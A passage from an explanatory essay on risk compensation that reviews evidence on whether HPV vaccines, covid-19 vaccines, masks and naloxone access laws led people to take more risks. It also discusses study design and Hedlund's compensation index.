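5. They divided that by the change in vaccination at the cut-off, because only girls who had the vaccine could respond to it. Their results imply a change of about 41 percentage points there, so an effect of −0.25 cases per 1,000 eligible girls becomes −0.25/0.41, or −0.61 per 1,000 vaccinated girls.

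| Outcome | Extra cases per 1,000 eligible girls | Extra cases per 1,000 vaccinated girls | Change in risk with vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy or infection | −0.25 | −0.61 | −4% (−19% to +14%) |
| Pregnancy | +0.29 | +0.70 | −1% (−21% to +23%) |
| Infection | −2.00 | −4.92 | −19% (−38% to +5%) |

None of these changes is statistically significant. (The extra cases and the percentages come from different equations, which is why pregnancy has a plus sign in two columns and a minus sign in the third.)

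Simpler comparisons of the same girls would have been misleading in both directions. The share of girls with a pregnancy or infection fell from 6.3 per cent for those born in 1992 to 5.3 per cent for those born in 1995. Comparing all the eligible girls with all the older ones shows 6.5 fewer cases per 1,000, which would suggest that the vaccine made girls more careful. Once Smith and colleagues allowed for the trend, almost none of that difference remained at the cut-off.

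Comparing only December births with January births would have made the vaccine look harmful. In every year, girls born from January to March had a higher risk than those born later in the year, probably because they were the oldest in their class. The researchers therefore accounted for season of birth.

The combined result limits any increase in risk to about 14 per cent, but that limit is slightly too low. Smith and colleagues think doctors recorded some cases of genital warts under a general code for venereal disease. Because the vaccine prevents warts, those cases would fall even if behaviour stayed the same, which could hide a rise in other infections. They consider pregnancy the better indicator, and its range extends to a 23 per cent increase.

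An increase of that size would still offset little of the vaccine's benefit. Suppose the vaccine removes 70 per cent of the risk of cervical cancer and girls' exposure to HPV then rises by 23 per cent. The remaining risk is 0.30 × 1.23, or 37 per cent of the original. The vaccine then reduces risk by 63 per cent instead of 70, so the extra exposure offsets a tenth of the benefit. Exposure would have to more than triple to offset all of it. A parent who refuses the vaccine for fear of this response gives up all of its protection to avoid losing, at worst, about a tenth. The extra pregnancies would be a separate harm, at most about nine per 1,000 vaccinated girls.

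The design assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the cut-off. Smith and colleagues knew of no sex education programme that began with the vaccine. The comparison could also miss a wider effect, because girls in neighbouring school years go to the same parties and date the same boys. If the vaccine had made teenagers in general more relaxed about sex, both groups would have changed.

### Whole provinces and states

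Surveys of an entire population can detect that kind of general change. British Columbia introduced the vaccine in schools in 2008 for girls in grades 6 and 9, according to the University of British Columbia's news release *Teen girls did not engage in riskier sexual activity after HPV vaccine*. Gina Ogilvie and colleagues compared surveys of pupils in grades 7 to 12 from before and after the programme began. By 2013 the programme had reached all of those grades.

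HealthDay (2018) reported that the share of girls who said they had ever had sex fell from 21.3 to 18.3 per cent. According to a summary by SARAVYC, a university research centre on young people's health, the number of partners did not change significantly between 2003 and 2013, while use of condoms and other contraception rose and pregnancies fell.

These figures are good evidence against a large increase in risky behaviour across the province, but weaker evidence against a small one. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how far sexual activity would have fallen without the vaccine. If it would have fallen to 17.5 per cent, the programme could have raised it slightly and the survey results would be the same. In Ontario, the share of girls with a pregnancy fell from 4.3 per cent of those born in 1992 to 4.1 per cent of those born in 1993, although both groups were too old for the free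 vaccine.

Cook, Venkataramani and colleagues (2018), in *Legislation to Increase Uptake of HPV Vaccination and Adolescent Sexual Behaviors*, used school surveys from 2001 to 2015 to study American state laws meant to increase HPV vaccination. They compared 16 states that passed such laws with 25 that had none (American Academy of Pediatrics release, 2018). The sample included more than 800,000 teenagers (Contemporary Pediatrics, *Education on HPV vaccine doesn’t influence teens’ sexual behaviors*). The researchers found no significant link between the laws and teenagers' sexual activity or condom use.

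The huge sample can't make up for a weak treatment, in this case the state laws. These ranged from awareness programmes in schools to incentives for insurers to pay for the vaccine. According to University of Michigan's *Promoting the HPV vaccine doesn’t lead to more teen sex, study shows*, the researchers recorded only whether a law existed, not how well a state carried it out. If a law raised vaccination by five percentage points and each newly vaccinated teenager became 20 per cent more likely to have sex, teenage sexual activity would rise by only about 1 per cent (0.05 × 0.20), which ordinary differences between states could easily hide. The study is therefore better evidence on whether such laws encourage teenage sex than on how vaccinated people behave.

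### Results that point the other way

The main contrary evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* surveyed girls aged 16 and 17 every six months for two years. All had been eligible for a catch-up campaign that offered the vaccine to girls past the usual age. Vaccinated girls had 0.71 times the odds of using a condom with a steady partner (range 0.56 to 0.89) compared with unvaccinated girls. They were also more likely to be sexually active, and this difference grew over time.

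Selection explains some of this, because vaccinated girls also drank more alcohol and were more likely to live in towns, and a vaccine can't cause either. They were considerably more likely to use contraceptives, so many may have been on the pill and seen less need for condoms with a steady boyfriend. They also had slightly fewer lifetime partners, which doesn't fit a general loss of caution.

The growing difference in sexual activity is harder to dismiss, because fixed differences between the two groups' families should not make it grow. They still could if girls from the two groups tend to start having sex at different ages. The estimate is also only just statistically significant, and the sample had become quite selective. Of 19,939 girls invited, 2,989 answered the first questionnaire and 1,574 the last.

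Two reports from one Danish research group seem to contradict each other. In 2019 the group reported that vaccinated pupils were more likely than unvaccinated pupils to stop using condoms, although they knew more about sexually transmitted infections and had not started having sex any earlier. In *Adolescence, sexually transmitted infections and human papillomavirus vaccination*, Christensen, Andersen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 866 ninth-graders in the municipality of Tønder between 2020 and 2024. Among pupils who used contraception, 64 per cent of the vaccinated used condoms, compared with 56 per cent of the unvaccinated.

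The newer result is weak evidence that the vaccine makes pupils more careful. Only about 150 of the pupils had ever had sex, and in a group that small a gap of eight percentage points could easily be chance, even though Christensen and colleagues report it as significant. They also classed pupils as unvaccinated if they didn't know whether they had had the vaccine. A 15-year-old who doesn't know their vaccination status may also know less about condoms, so this classification could have produced some of the difference.

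Both Danish findings could nevertheless be correct, because one concerns how many pupils use condoms and the other how many stop using them. Suppose 70 of 100 vaccinated pupils and 55 of 100 unvaccinated pupils use a condom the first time they have sex, and 30 per cent of the users in each group later switch to the pill. Then 21 vaccinated pupils stop using condoms, compared with about 17 unvaccinated pupils, even though the vaccinated group still uses condoms more and the vaccine has not changed anyone's behaviour. In the 2026 survey, condom use also fell between the first and the most recent time respondents had sex, while pill use rose, but the sample was too small to show whether vaccination contributed.

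Vaccinated women might also skip screening for cervical cancer, and this could do more damage than a change in their sex lives. Suppose that the vaccine and regular screening would each prevent 70 per cent of cervical cancers. A woman who gave up screening after being vaccinated would have 30 per cent of the original risk, the same as she had with screening alone, so she would have gained no protection overall. The two reviews covered sexual behaviour and its consequences, so their reassuring conclusions don't extend to screening.

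### Why the response may be small

One likely reason is age. Girls in Ontario could have the vaccine at about 13, when most have no sexual habits to change. In Tønder only a fifth of pupils had had sex by about 15. A girl may have had the injection several years before she makes decisions about sex. She has also never had sex without the vaccine's protection, so she can't notice the kind of difference that Streff thought his go-kart drivers noticed when they put on a seat belt between sets of laps.

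Parents also usually decide whether a girl gets the HPV vaccine, so her vaccination doesn't show that she wants to take more sexual risks. By contrast, adults who ask for PrEP are often thinking about how the danger of HIV already affects their sex lives, and some men want the drug so that they can stop using condoms.

Many teenagers also seem to have had little fear of HPV. When Christensen and colleagues showed pupils a list of infections, 87 per cent knew chlamydia and 79 per cent HIV, but only 38 per cent knew HPV. Turiho, Muhwezi and colleagues (2015), in *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality*, found that only 23 per cent of vaccinated girls in western Uganda were knowledgeable about the virus and the vaccine. Vaccination also made no difference to how risky the girls thought sex was. In Trammell's terms, there was little restraint for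 the vaccine to remove. In the models where a vaccine makes everyone worse off, it does so only if people were holding back because of the infection it prevents.

The vaccine also leaves most of the reasons for caution in place. Suppose HPV makes up a tenth of the danger that a girl associates with sex, and the vaccine removes all of it. Even if she then took enough extra risk to restore the old level of danger, her exposure would rise by only about 11 per cent (1/0.9), which the Ontario study could not have detected. Kasting and colleagues rightly say the evidence gives no support to risk homeostasis as applied to this vaccine, but it doesn't refute the theory either, because a full response to a small change in perceived danger would look much like no response.

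If risk compensation occurs, girls who wrongly believe that the vaccine protects them against other infections should respond more strongly. One study in Kasting and colleagues' review tested this among vaccinated girls and women. Among those aged 16 to 21 who had not yet had sex, those with the mistaken belief had 0.13 times the odds of starting in the next six months. The belief did not reduce condom use either. The lower odds are the opposite of what risk compensation predicts, but an effect that large probably reflects some other difference between the groups, such as how much thought they had given to sex.

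Researchers can't easily tell which of these explanations matters most, because school programmes combine all of them. The Dutch results come from older girls, who probably had more say in the decision and more sexual experience. A larger response among them would fit the first two explanations, but it would also fit selection, which is harder to rule out when girls decide for themselves. A birth-date cut-off for free vaccination in the late teens or twenties would separate selection from those two explanations.

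## Contacts and precautions after covid-19 vaccines and masks

Covid-19 vaccination is a harder test of risk compensation than HPV vaccination. Many teenagers gave HPV little thought, but by the end of 2020 people were avoiding friends, relatives and workplaces because of covid-19. These precautions were burdensome, and many people hoped the vaccines would let them stop. In Trammell's terms, there was a lot of restraint to remove. *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation* (Ioannidis, 2021) suggests that, for this reason, risk compensation might be much larger than in driving or sexual behaviour.

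### Before and after the first dose in Britain

In *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, Buckell, Jones and colleagues (2023) used a government survey that repeatedly questioned people in randomly chosen households. Their main analysis covers 161,309 adults aged 18 to 64 between October 2020 and September 2021. All of them were vaccinated at some point, so the results don't depend on comparing people who accept vaccines with people who refuse them. People of similar age had their first doses at different times, which let the researchers separate the effects of the dose and the date.

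Contacts were already rising before people had the vaccine, and they kept rising at about the same rate afterwards. For example, the chance of reporting any physical contact with someone under 18 from another household grew by 4.8 percentage points per 100 days before the first dose and 4.7 after it. Between two and seven weeks after the dose, more than about a third of a percentage point of extra contact of this kind would fall outside the margin of error. Visits to other people's homes grew more slowly after vaccination than before, whereas risk compensation would make them grow faster.

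The only clear increase was in physical contacts with adults under 70. It appeared around the day of the injection and soon disappeared, so it was probably contact with the person giving the injection. Yet only 36 per cent of people reported any physical contact in the week they were vaccinated. Some may not have counted the nurse, but others probably under-reported their contacts in general. The survey also didn't distinguish contacts in a nightclub from contacts at a doctor's appointment.

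People could also take risks before a vaccine has had time to work. Buckell and colleagues mention a Dutch health minister who suggested that people could go partying the day after a single dose, but they found no sign that people in Britain took more risks right after vaccination. In a much smaller British study, *Reduction of Precautionary Behaviour following Vaccination against COVID-19*, Desrichard, Moussaoui and Ofosu (2022) asked 765 people about 14 precautions before and after the vaccination programme began. The vaccinated had not given up more of them than the unvaccinated.

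### Age limits in the United States and South Korea

Most governments vaccinated older people first. Older people have fewer contacts anyway, which distorts a simple comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. But an age limit, like the one in Ontario, lets researchers compare people just above and just below it who were living under the same restrictions at the same time.

In *The Ex-Ante Moral Hazard Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines*, Agrawal, Sood and Whaley (2022) compared the precautions taken by people just over and just under 65, using a panel of about 9,500 American adults. "Ex-ante moral hazard" is economists' term for taking less care because one is insured. In February and March 2021, 52 per cent of people aged 65 to 69 had received a dose, compared with 24 per cent of those aged 60 to 64. People just over 65 were no less likely to wear masks or to avoid crowds and restaurants,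 and they were about four percentage points more likely to wash their hands.

This test has limited sensitivity because the age limit changed the vaccination status of only about one person in four. If those people had become 10 percentage points less likely to wear a mask, the difference at age 65 would have been 2.4 points.

Agrawal and colleagues also used differences between states in when people became eligible for vaccination. Florida, for example, opened vaccination to everyone over 65 in December 2020, while Colorado made people aged 65 to 69 wait until March. Vaccinated people were 11.5 percentage points more likely than others to wear masks and 11.8 points more likely to avoid crowds. Both differences disappeared when the researchers used only the variation in vaccination that came from the eligibility rules, so selection probably explains them. The result was the same when they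 compared people in the same state and week, which removes the effect of any change in that state's restrictions.

More than eight weeks after vaccination, however, people were 13.6 percentage points less likely to wear a mask. The other three precautions also declined, though not significantly. This could be slow compensation, but in May 2021 the federal health agency told fully vaccinated Americans that they could stop wearing masks in most places, and some may have followed that advice. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that there was little response in the short term, which is fair for the first two months but less certain after that.

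People's beliefs may explain the weak early response. Vaccination lowered their estimated chance of dying if infected by about 61 per cent, but it didn't change their estimated chance of catching the virus. Agrawal and colleagues call these beliefs accurate. But early trials of some vaccines had found more than 90 per cent fewer documented infections, so people may have underestimated their protection at first and had less reason to relax their precautions.

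South Korea provides a more precise comparison. People born before the end of 1961 could have a first dose from early June 2021, while those born just after had to wait until 26 July. Hwang, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Compensation after COVID-19 Vaccination*, found that in July the share with a first dose was 66 percentage points higher on the older side of the cut-off. They then looked for differences in behaviour in three sets of data:

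- Card records for 394,930 people showed no increase in purchases made in person. The researchers put any effect at no more than 1.57 per cent, which would be about 2.4 per cent among the people who had the vaccine because of the cut-off (1.57/0.66).
- Airline records showed no increase in domestic flights, but flights are rare, so this result is less precise.
- In a telephone survey of 3,018 people, those on the older side were no more likely to meet friends, eat out or take part in other social activities.

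Card payments measure contact imperfectly, because a person can meet five friends for dinner and pay once or not at all. A bigger limitation is that the rules hardly changed during the study. Restaurants had to close at 10 p.m. for most of it, large private gatherings were illegal, and everyone had to wear a mask. Hwang and colleagues think these rules, and the social pressure to obey them, are the most likely reason the study found no response to vaccination. The stable rules made the comparison cleaner but left people less room to respond. The study is therefore good evidence about the effect of vaccination under restrictions, but poor evidence about what vaccinated people do when restrictions end.

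### Studies that found less caution

Several comparisons suggest that vaccinated people became less careful. Goldszmidt, Petherick and colleagues (2021), in *Protective Behaviors Against COVID-19 by Individual Vaccination Status in 12 Countries*, surveyed people with no, one or two doses, and according to Hwang and colleagues the fully vaccinated were less likely to keep their distance. But a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether these people had been more careful before vaccination. The difference may have arisen because people who had to meet customers every day were keener to get the vaccine.

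Hwang and colleagues also cite studies from Japan, Britain and Israel in which infections rose slightly in the first few weeks after a first dose. Some researchers took this as a sign that people had relaxed too early. Other differences between the groups could also explain the rise, and the British survey found no lasting rise in contacts at that stage.

American survey data that follow the same people over time are harder to dismiss. They show that indoor dining, shopping and attendance at religious services rose by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points more among the vaccinated than among the unvaccinated. But people chose whether and when to get vaccinated, and they may have done so because they already planned to go out again. Even then, the vaccine may have made them willing to carry out the plan. Comparisons at an age limit can miss such people, because they measure the effect only on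 those whose vaccination depended on the limit.

### When the whole population is vaccinated

In an analysis of 501,679 people in England and Scotland, Buckell and colleagues found a much stronger link between behaviour and the share of the local population that had been vaccinated. As that share rose, the estimated chance of any physical contact with someone over 70 increased from almost zero to between 10 and 15 per cent. Among people who worked or studied, the chance of doing so outside the home increased from 18 to 62 per cent.

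People may have been responding to other people being protected. A healthy 30-year-old who stayed away from his grandmother for her sake has more reason to visit after her injection than after his own. But the researchers found little support for this within households. They followed 7,626 unvaccinated adults who lived with someone vulnerable, and almost nothing changed after the vulnerable people they lived with had their first dose.

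The main rival explanation is that restrictions were lifted. Governments relaxed their rules partly because vaccination was going well, so contacts could have risen even if nobody felt safer. Buckell and colleagues adjusted for each region's trend over time and still found a link, but they acknowledge that they can't distinguish people who followed new guidance from people who judged the risk for themselves.

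Another of their results suggests that the adjustment did not fully work. The estimated chance of commuting by public transport fell from 43 to 7 per cent as vaccination rose, although only 11 per cent of all responses reported commuting that way. The researchers suggest that people returned to work by car, which could explain a fall but is unlikely to explain one that large.

Before-and-after comparisons also depend on when they start. *Pandemic risk-related behaviour change in England*, based on more than two million survey responses, shows that precautions peaked in January 2021, during a winter wave and before most people had been vaccinated. Almost any comparison of that winter with the following summer would show a drop in caution, whether or not vaccines caused it.

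### How many extra contacts would cancel the protection

Ioannidis worked out how far exposure must rise to cancel a vaccine's benefit. He assumed that the vaccine makes a share E of people completely immune and does nothing for the rest. If A is the chance that an unvaccinated person would be infected at the old level of exposure, the break-even point is:

exposure multiple = log[(1 − A − E)/(1 − E)] / log(1 − A)

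When infection is rare, this is close to 1/(1 − E), the full-offset formula used earlier for other measures. The table applies it to a vaccine whose protection fades. The last two columns each use an increase from Buckell and colleagues' population analysis as if it were the rise in a person's total exposure. They give the risk of infection as a share of the risk before vaccination and before that rise.

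| Protection against infection | Break-even exposure if A is 1% | Break-even exposure if A is 10% | Risk if exposure rises like work outside the home (3.4 times) | Risk if it rises like visits to other homes (1.2 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22 times | None | 17% | 6% |
| 80% | 5.1 times | 6.6 times | 69% | 25% |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.7 times | 138% | 49% |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 207% | 74% |

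With 95 per cent protection, even the larger increase in contacts leaves people much safer than before. If protection drops below about 71 per cent, that increase makes them more likely to be infected than before. The smaller increase does so only if protection drops below about 19 per cent. Total exposure probably rose by an amount between the two, because people who went back to work did not increase every other kind of contact as much.

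Waning vaccine protection is dangerous because people can't feel it. A person may settle into riskier habits when the vaccine is at its strongest and keep them as it weakens. Those habits then offset more of the remaining protection, even though behaviour has stopped changing. A booster restores the protection, but people need to know they're due for one.

If people would have gone back to work anyway because the rules had changed, a vaccine with 60 per cent protection still removes 60 per cent of their risk, so the table doesn't mean that anyone would be better off unvaccinated. The "none" in the table also depends on Ioannidis's assumption that some people are completely immune. If the vaccine instead reduces the risk from every exposure, about 21 times the exposure would cancel its benefit.

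It takes a larger increase in exposure to offset a vaccine's protection against death than its protection against infection. Suppose the vaccine prevents 60 per cent of infections and halves the chance that an infected person dies. The risk of death is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent of the original, so exposure would have to rise fivefold to restore it.

Ioannidis was most worried about nursing homes, where staff make many of the decisions that expose residents to infection. If staff relax their precautions because the residents have been vaccinated, the residents bear the extra risk. The vaccine may also work less well for residents because they are frail, and the trials had not tested it in nursing homes.

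### Masks and distance

The World Health Organization did not recommend masks for the public until June 2020, partly because it feared they would give people a false sense of security. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) found little reason to worry that people who wear masks neglect hygiene. The evidence on whether they keep less distance from others is more mixed.

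In *Risk compensation during COVID-19*, Luckman, Zeitoun and colleagues (2021) showed people drawings of everyday scenes and asked how close they would stand, sit or walk to a stranger. Participants chose shorter distances if either person wore a mask. The effect was stronger among people who believed that masks work, and it was stronger among people under 40 than among those over 65. This is good evidence that people see masks and distance as substitutes, but choosing a distance in a drawing takes little effort and carries no risk of infection.

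Real encounters show a similar response. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports a field and a laboratory experiment in which people came closer to someone in a mask. Those whose sense of danger didn't change kept the same distance. The researchers took this as support for risk homeostasis, but they also calculated that coming closer offset only part of the mask's protection, even for people who stand unusually close and masks that filter only half of the particles. A partial offset fits ordinary risk compensation better than risk homeostasis.

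Other researchers found no such effect in public places, or found the opposite. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* reports a null result from the Netherlands. In a field experiment, Seres, Balleyer and colleagues (2021) found that people kept further from someone in a mask (*Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*). A mask can make a stranger seem safer, but it can also suggest that the wearer wants others to keep away. Which impression people form could depend on how common masks are and whether the law requires them.

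Laws can also affect how often people go out, which a study of distance would miss. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after mask orders. For someone who previously spent six hours a day away from home, that is 3 to 7 per cent more time out. Masks would need to cut the risk per hour by only about 6 per cent to offset the larger increase. But the most notable rise was in visits to restaurants, where people take their masks off to eat. Yan and colleagues could not say whether infections rose or fell as a result.

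### The trial in Bangladeshi villages

Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, randomised whole villages so that their comparison would not depend on who chose to wear a mask. Their trial covered 342,183 adults in 600 villages. In half of the villages, the researchers gave out free masks, explained why masks mattered, reminded people in public places to wear them and asked local leaders to set an example.

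People exaggerate their precautions, so it matters that observers recorded what they did. In a telephone survey in April 2020, more than 80 per cent of Bangladeshis said they wore a mask. Observers saw 51 per cent wearing one in May and 26 per cent in June. The American vaccine surveys also relied on self-reports.

| Behaviour observed | Villages without the programme | Villages with it |
|---|---|---|
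| Wearing a mask properly | 13.3% | 42.3% |
| Keeping a physical distance | 24.1% | 29.2% |

Distancing increased by about 5 percentage points overall, with a range from 4 to 6, and by 7.4 points in markets. In mosques nobody kept a distance in either group, probably because worshippers traditionally stand shoulder to shoulder. Observers saw about as many people in public places in both groups, so there was no sign that masks led people to go out more. But these counts were rough, because observers couldn't count everyone in a crowd.

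The trial is strong evidence that promoting masks in this way did not make people stand closer together. It doesn't show how a mask alone affects behaviour, because the villagers also heard repeatedly that covid-19 was serious. Abaluck and colleagues think this message encouraged distancing as well as mask-wearing. The message could have hidden a smaller tendency for people who felt protected to stand closer together, as counselling may have hidden a similar effect in the HIV trials.

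The combined effect is more useful to a government deciding whether to promote masks. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests were about 9 per cent lower in the villages with the programme, with a range from 18 per cent lower to no difference. The villagers knew they were wearing masks, so this figure includes the effect of any extra risks they took because of the masks.

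## How often reviews across fields find large compensation

In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau responded to fears that masks would make people careless by checking what had happened with earlier measures that raised the same concern. They used the most recent systematic review of each of five measures: cycling helmets, skiing helmets, male circumcision, PrEP and HPV vaccination. None of the reviews found good evidence of riskier behaviour or reported that behaviour had cancelled a measure's benefit.

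### What the count includes

The five reviews vary in how well they test for compensation. The one on circumcision found "little evidence from the few studies available", which could mean that there was little compensation or that there was little research. The one on skiing compared people who wore helmets with people who didn't, so existing differences between the two groups could have hidden a change in behaviour.

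The PrEP review pooled randomised trials. In the two trials that reported a combined figure for bacterial infections, they were 14 per cent more common with PrEP, with a range from 3 per cent less common to 34 per cent more. That range includes most of the rise that studies of open PrEP use suggest. Mantzari and colleagues note that an earlier review of observational studies reported compensation, but they trust the trials more because randomisation reduces bias. Trials are the better evidence for most questions, but most PrEP trials used a placebo, which hides compensation, so here they are biased towards finding none.

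They also found six randomised trials of masks that had recorded hand hygiene, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. Handwashing did not fall in any of them. In three, however, the people who got masks also got soap or sanitiser and instructions to use it. The two trials that gave out only masks are more informative, and in both, the mask group reported washing their hands more often. None of the six was designed to study compensation.

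The count does not include road safety, so it omits the anti-lock brake trial with Munich taxi drivers, one of the better pieces of evidence for a large offset. Mantzari and colleagues call road safety one of the most contested areas and say it lacks a robust synthesis.

A tally of road studies would depend heavily on what counts as a positive result. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid lists 13 papers that attribute the disappointing results of seat belts to riskier driving. One is William Evans and John Graham's study of American belt laws, which found about 8 per cent fewer deaths among car occupants, roughly what engineers had predicted. Another is Harvey and Durbin's 1986 study of the British law, which found 23 per cent fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8 per cent more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent more among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin left open whether something else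 had caused the increases. Both papers count as positive if the question is whether harm rose anywhere, but not if it is whether compensation cancelled the benefit.

The reviews therefore contain very few cases in which riskier behaviour cancelled all of a measure's protection. They are much less informative about partial losses, because they mostly record whether behaviour changed and do not estimate how much protection was lost.

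### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund surveyed the evidence for and against compensation in his lecture in 2000. He also proposed a "compensation index" for judging in advance whether people are likely to compensate for a particular measure. As Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid explains, it has four parts:

- **Visibility:** people notice the measure.
- **Effect:** it makes the task physically different, or changes how people feel about the danger.
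- **Motivation:** they have something to gain from behaving differently.
- **Control:** nobody is closely controlling what they do.

Hedlund expected little or no compensation if any of the four was missing. The table applies them to measures from earlier sections:

| Measure | Noticed | Affects the user | Motive to change | Free to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | Riskier driving, no clear fall in accidents |
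| Airbags | Barely | Not before a crash | Some | Yes | Disputed |
| PrEP | Yes | Yes | Strong for many | Yes | Less condom use, little loss of HIV protection |
| HPV vaccine at about 13 | Yes | Little | Weak | Partly | No clear change |
| Covid-19 vaccine in South Korea | Yes | Yes | Strong | No | No detectable change |
| First covid-19 dose in Britain | Yes | Yes | Strong | Partly | Contacts rose no faster than before |

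The conditions fit most of these results. The clearest contrast is between the taxi drivers, who met all four conditions, and the South Koreans, who had strong reasons to go out more but lived under strict rules. The British result fits less well, because people had some freedom and a strong motive but still didn't change their behaviour after their own injection.

The index's four conditions predict whether behaviour will change, but not how much of the benefit the change will cancel. PrEP, for example, meets all four, and many users did stop using condoms, but they lost little of their protection against HIV.

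The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and it's easy to make them fit when the results are already known. This is worst for motive, because if a study finds no response, a defender of the index can always say that people must have had nothing to gain. Bjoernskau's *Hypotheses on risk compensation* calls a motive necessary but not sufficient, so a strong motive with no response wouldn't count against the index either. A proper test would have people rate new measures before anyone had studied them.

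Rune Elvik, a road safety researcher, thought the general theory was too vague to test, so in 2004 he proposed more specific predictions. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, he expected more compensation where drivers had already adapted to the danger. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road, for instance, will probably speed up after it is widened. This is close to restraint in Trammell's model.

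Elvik, like O'Neill and Williams, also expected more compensation for measures that prevent crashes than for those that make crashes less harmful. Several studies support him. The Oslo taxi researchers found more compensation for anti-lock brakes than for airbags, and Harless and Hoffer (2003) found stronger evidence of it for studded snow tyres than for devices that only reduce injuries. If Elvik is right, drivers were unlikely to compensate much for most of the devices in Peltzman's study.

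### Why the count could mislead

Weak tests make compensation look rarer than it is. Suppose 100 measures all lead to some compensation, and each has one study with a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. About 70 of the studies will report no significant effect. A reviewer who counts them will conclude that people usually don't compensate, although all 100 measures led to some compensation.

Selective publication can have the opposite effect. If none of the 100 measures changes behaviour, about five studies will still find a significant difference by chance. If journals print all five but only one in five of the others, readers will see 24 papers, about a fifth of which report an effect that doesn't exist. Only about half of these would suggest riskier behaviour, because chance differences go in both directions. In public health, a reassuring result may also be easier to publish than an alarming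 one, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

A loose count of risk compensation might include a surprising result from Gamble and Walker (2016), *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. Participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory tests of risk-taking, although they thought the helmet was only there to hold the device. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. If they are right, this is a real effect of wearing safety equipment, but it isn't risk compensation as defined here, because the helmet could not have protected participants from anything in the tests.

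Risky behaviour can also rise without causing more injuries. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a 2023 study of Israeli police records, cites one study in which men cycled faster with a helmet but women did not, and another in which helmets made no difference to speed. It also cites a meta-analysis that found helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any harm. These findings could all be correct. A man who rides slightly faster with a helmet can still be much less likely to injure his head.

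A review can't fix short follow-up, because combining short studies increases the sample size but doesn't give habits more time to change.

Researchers study a selective set of measures. If a company tries a safety device, sees workers become reckless and withdraws it, outside researchers are unlikely to evaluate it, so studies of the measures that survive will make compensation look rarer than it is. Governments may also reject harmless measures because they fear compensation. This biases the evidence the other way, because nobody can then study those measures and find no compensation. It is hard to say which happens more often.

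### The dispute over naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it quickly enough. By mid-2017 every American state had made it easier to get, for example by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, by the economists Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), argued that these laws had encouraged riskier drug use and had not reduced deaths overall. If wider access would otherwise have saved lives, this result would mean that riskier drug use fully offset the benefit.

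States passed their laws at different times, so Doleac and Mukherjee could compare places that already had a law with places that didn't. They used mainly monthly data from cities and counties, adjusted for local trends, other opioid policies and police numbers, and estimated these changes after a law took effect:

| Outcome in urban areas | Change |
|---|---|
| Google searches for "naloxone" | +7% |
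| Google searches for "drug rehab" | −1.4% |
| Arrests for possessing opioids | +17% |
| Arrests for selling opioids | +27% |
| Opioid-related emergency room visits | +15% |
| Opioid-related theft | +30% |
| Opioid-related deaths | No significant change |

They estimated that deaths in the Midwest had risen by 14 per cent. They found no sign that earlier trends explained the results, and the laws had no apparent effect on deaths from suicide, heart disease or road accidents.

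Even if these estimates are right, they don't measure compensation alone. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they can't separate people who take more risks because naloxone is nearby from people who survive an overdose and go on using drugs. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* (2018) that the second group is an intended result of the laws.

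But survival alone probably couldn't raise emergency visits by 15 per cent so quickly. Suppose ten of a city's 1,000 opioid users would die in a year without naloxone, and naloxone saves five of them. Even if each survivor went to hospital ten times as often as other users, visits would rise by at most about 5 per cent.

A change in who goes to hospital is more plausible. Alex Gertner, then a doctoral student, argued in a passage quoted by the website Notes on Liberty that people who receive naloxone are generally told to seek medical care afterwards. Many people who used to stay home after an overdose would then go to an emergency room, even if the number of overdoses stayed the same. This effect is similar to detection bias in the PrEP studies. A change in who goes to hospital doesn't explain the increase in theft, but Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making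 It Hard to Get?* quotes Doleac and Mukherjee as calling the social costs of the extra property crime "small".

Other critics questioned whether the data could show any effect. Gelman saw no clear pattern in the graphs once he ignored the fitted curves, and noted that the comparison relied on only 39 states that changed their laws between 2013 and 2015. He did not claim that the conclusions were wrong. The health writer Jan Greene reports that critics also objected that the laws varied a lot and the study period was too short. Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of their work and said their conclusions still held.

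The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022), keeps the main findings on emergency visits, theft and deaths. Doleac and Mukherjee dropped "moral hazard" from the title, and they now write in the abstract that naloxone has a "clear and important role in harm reduction" but may not reduce deaths much without other efforts.

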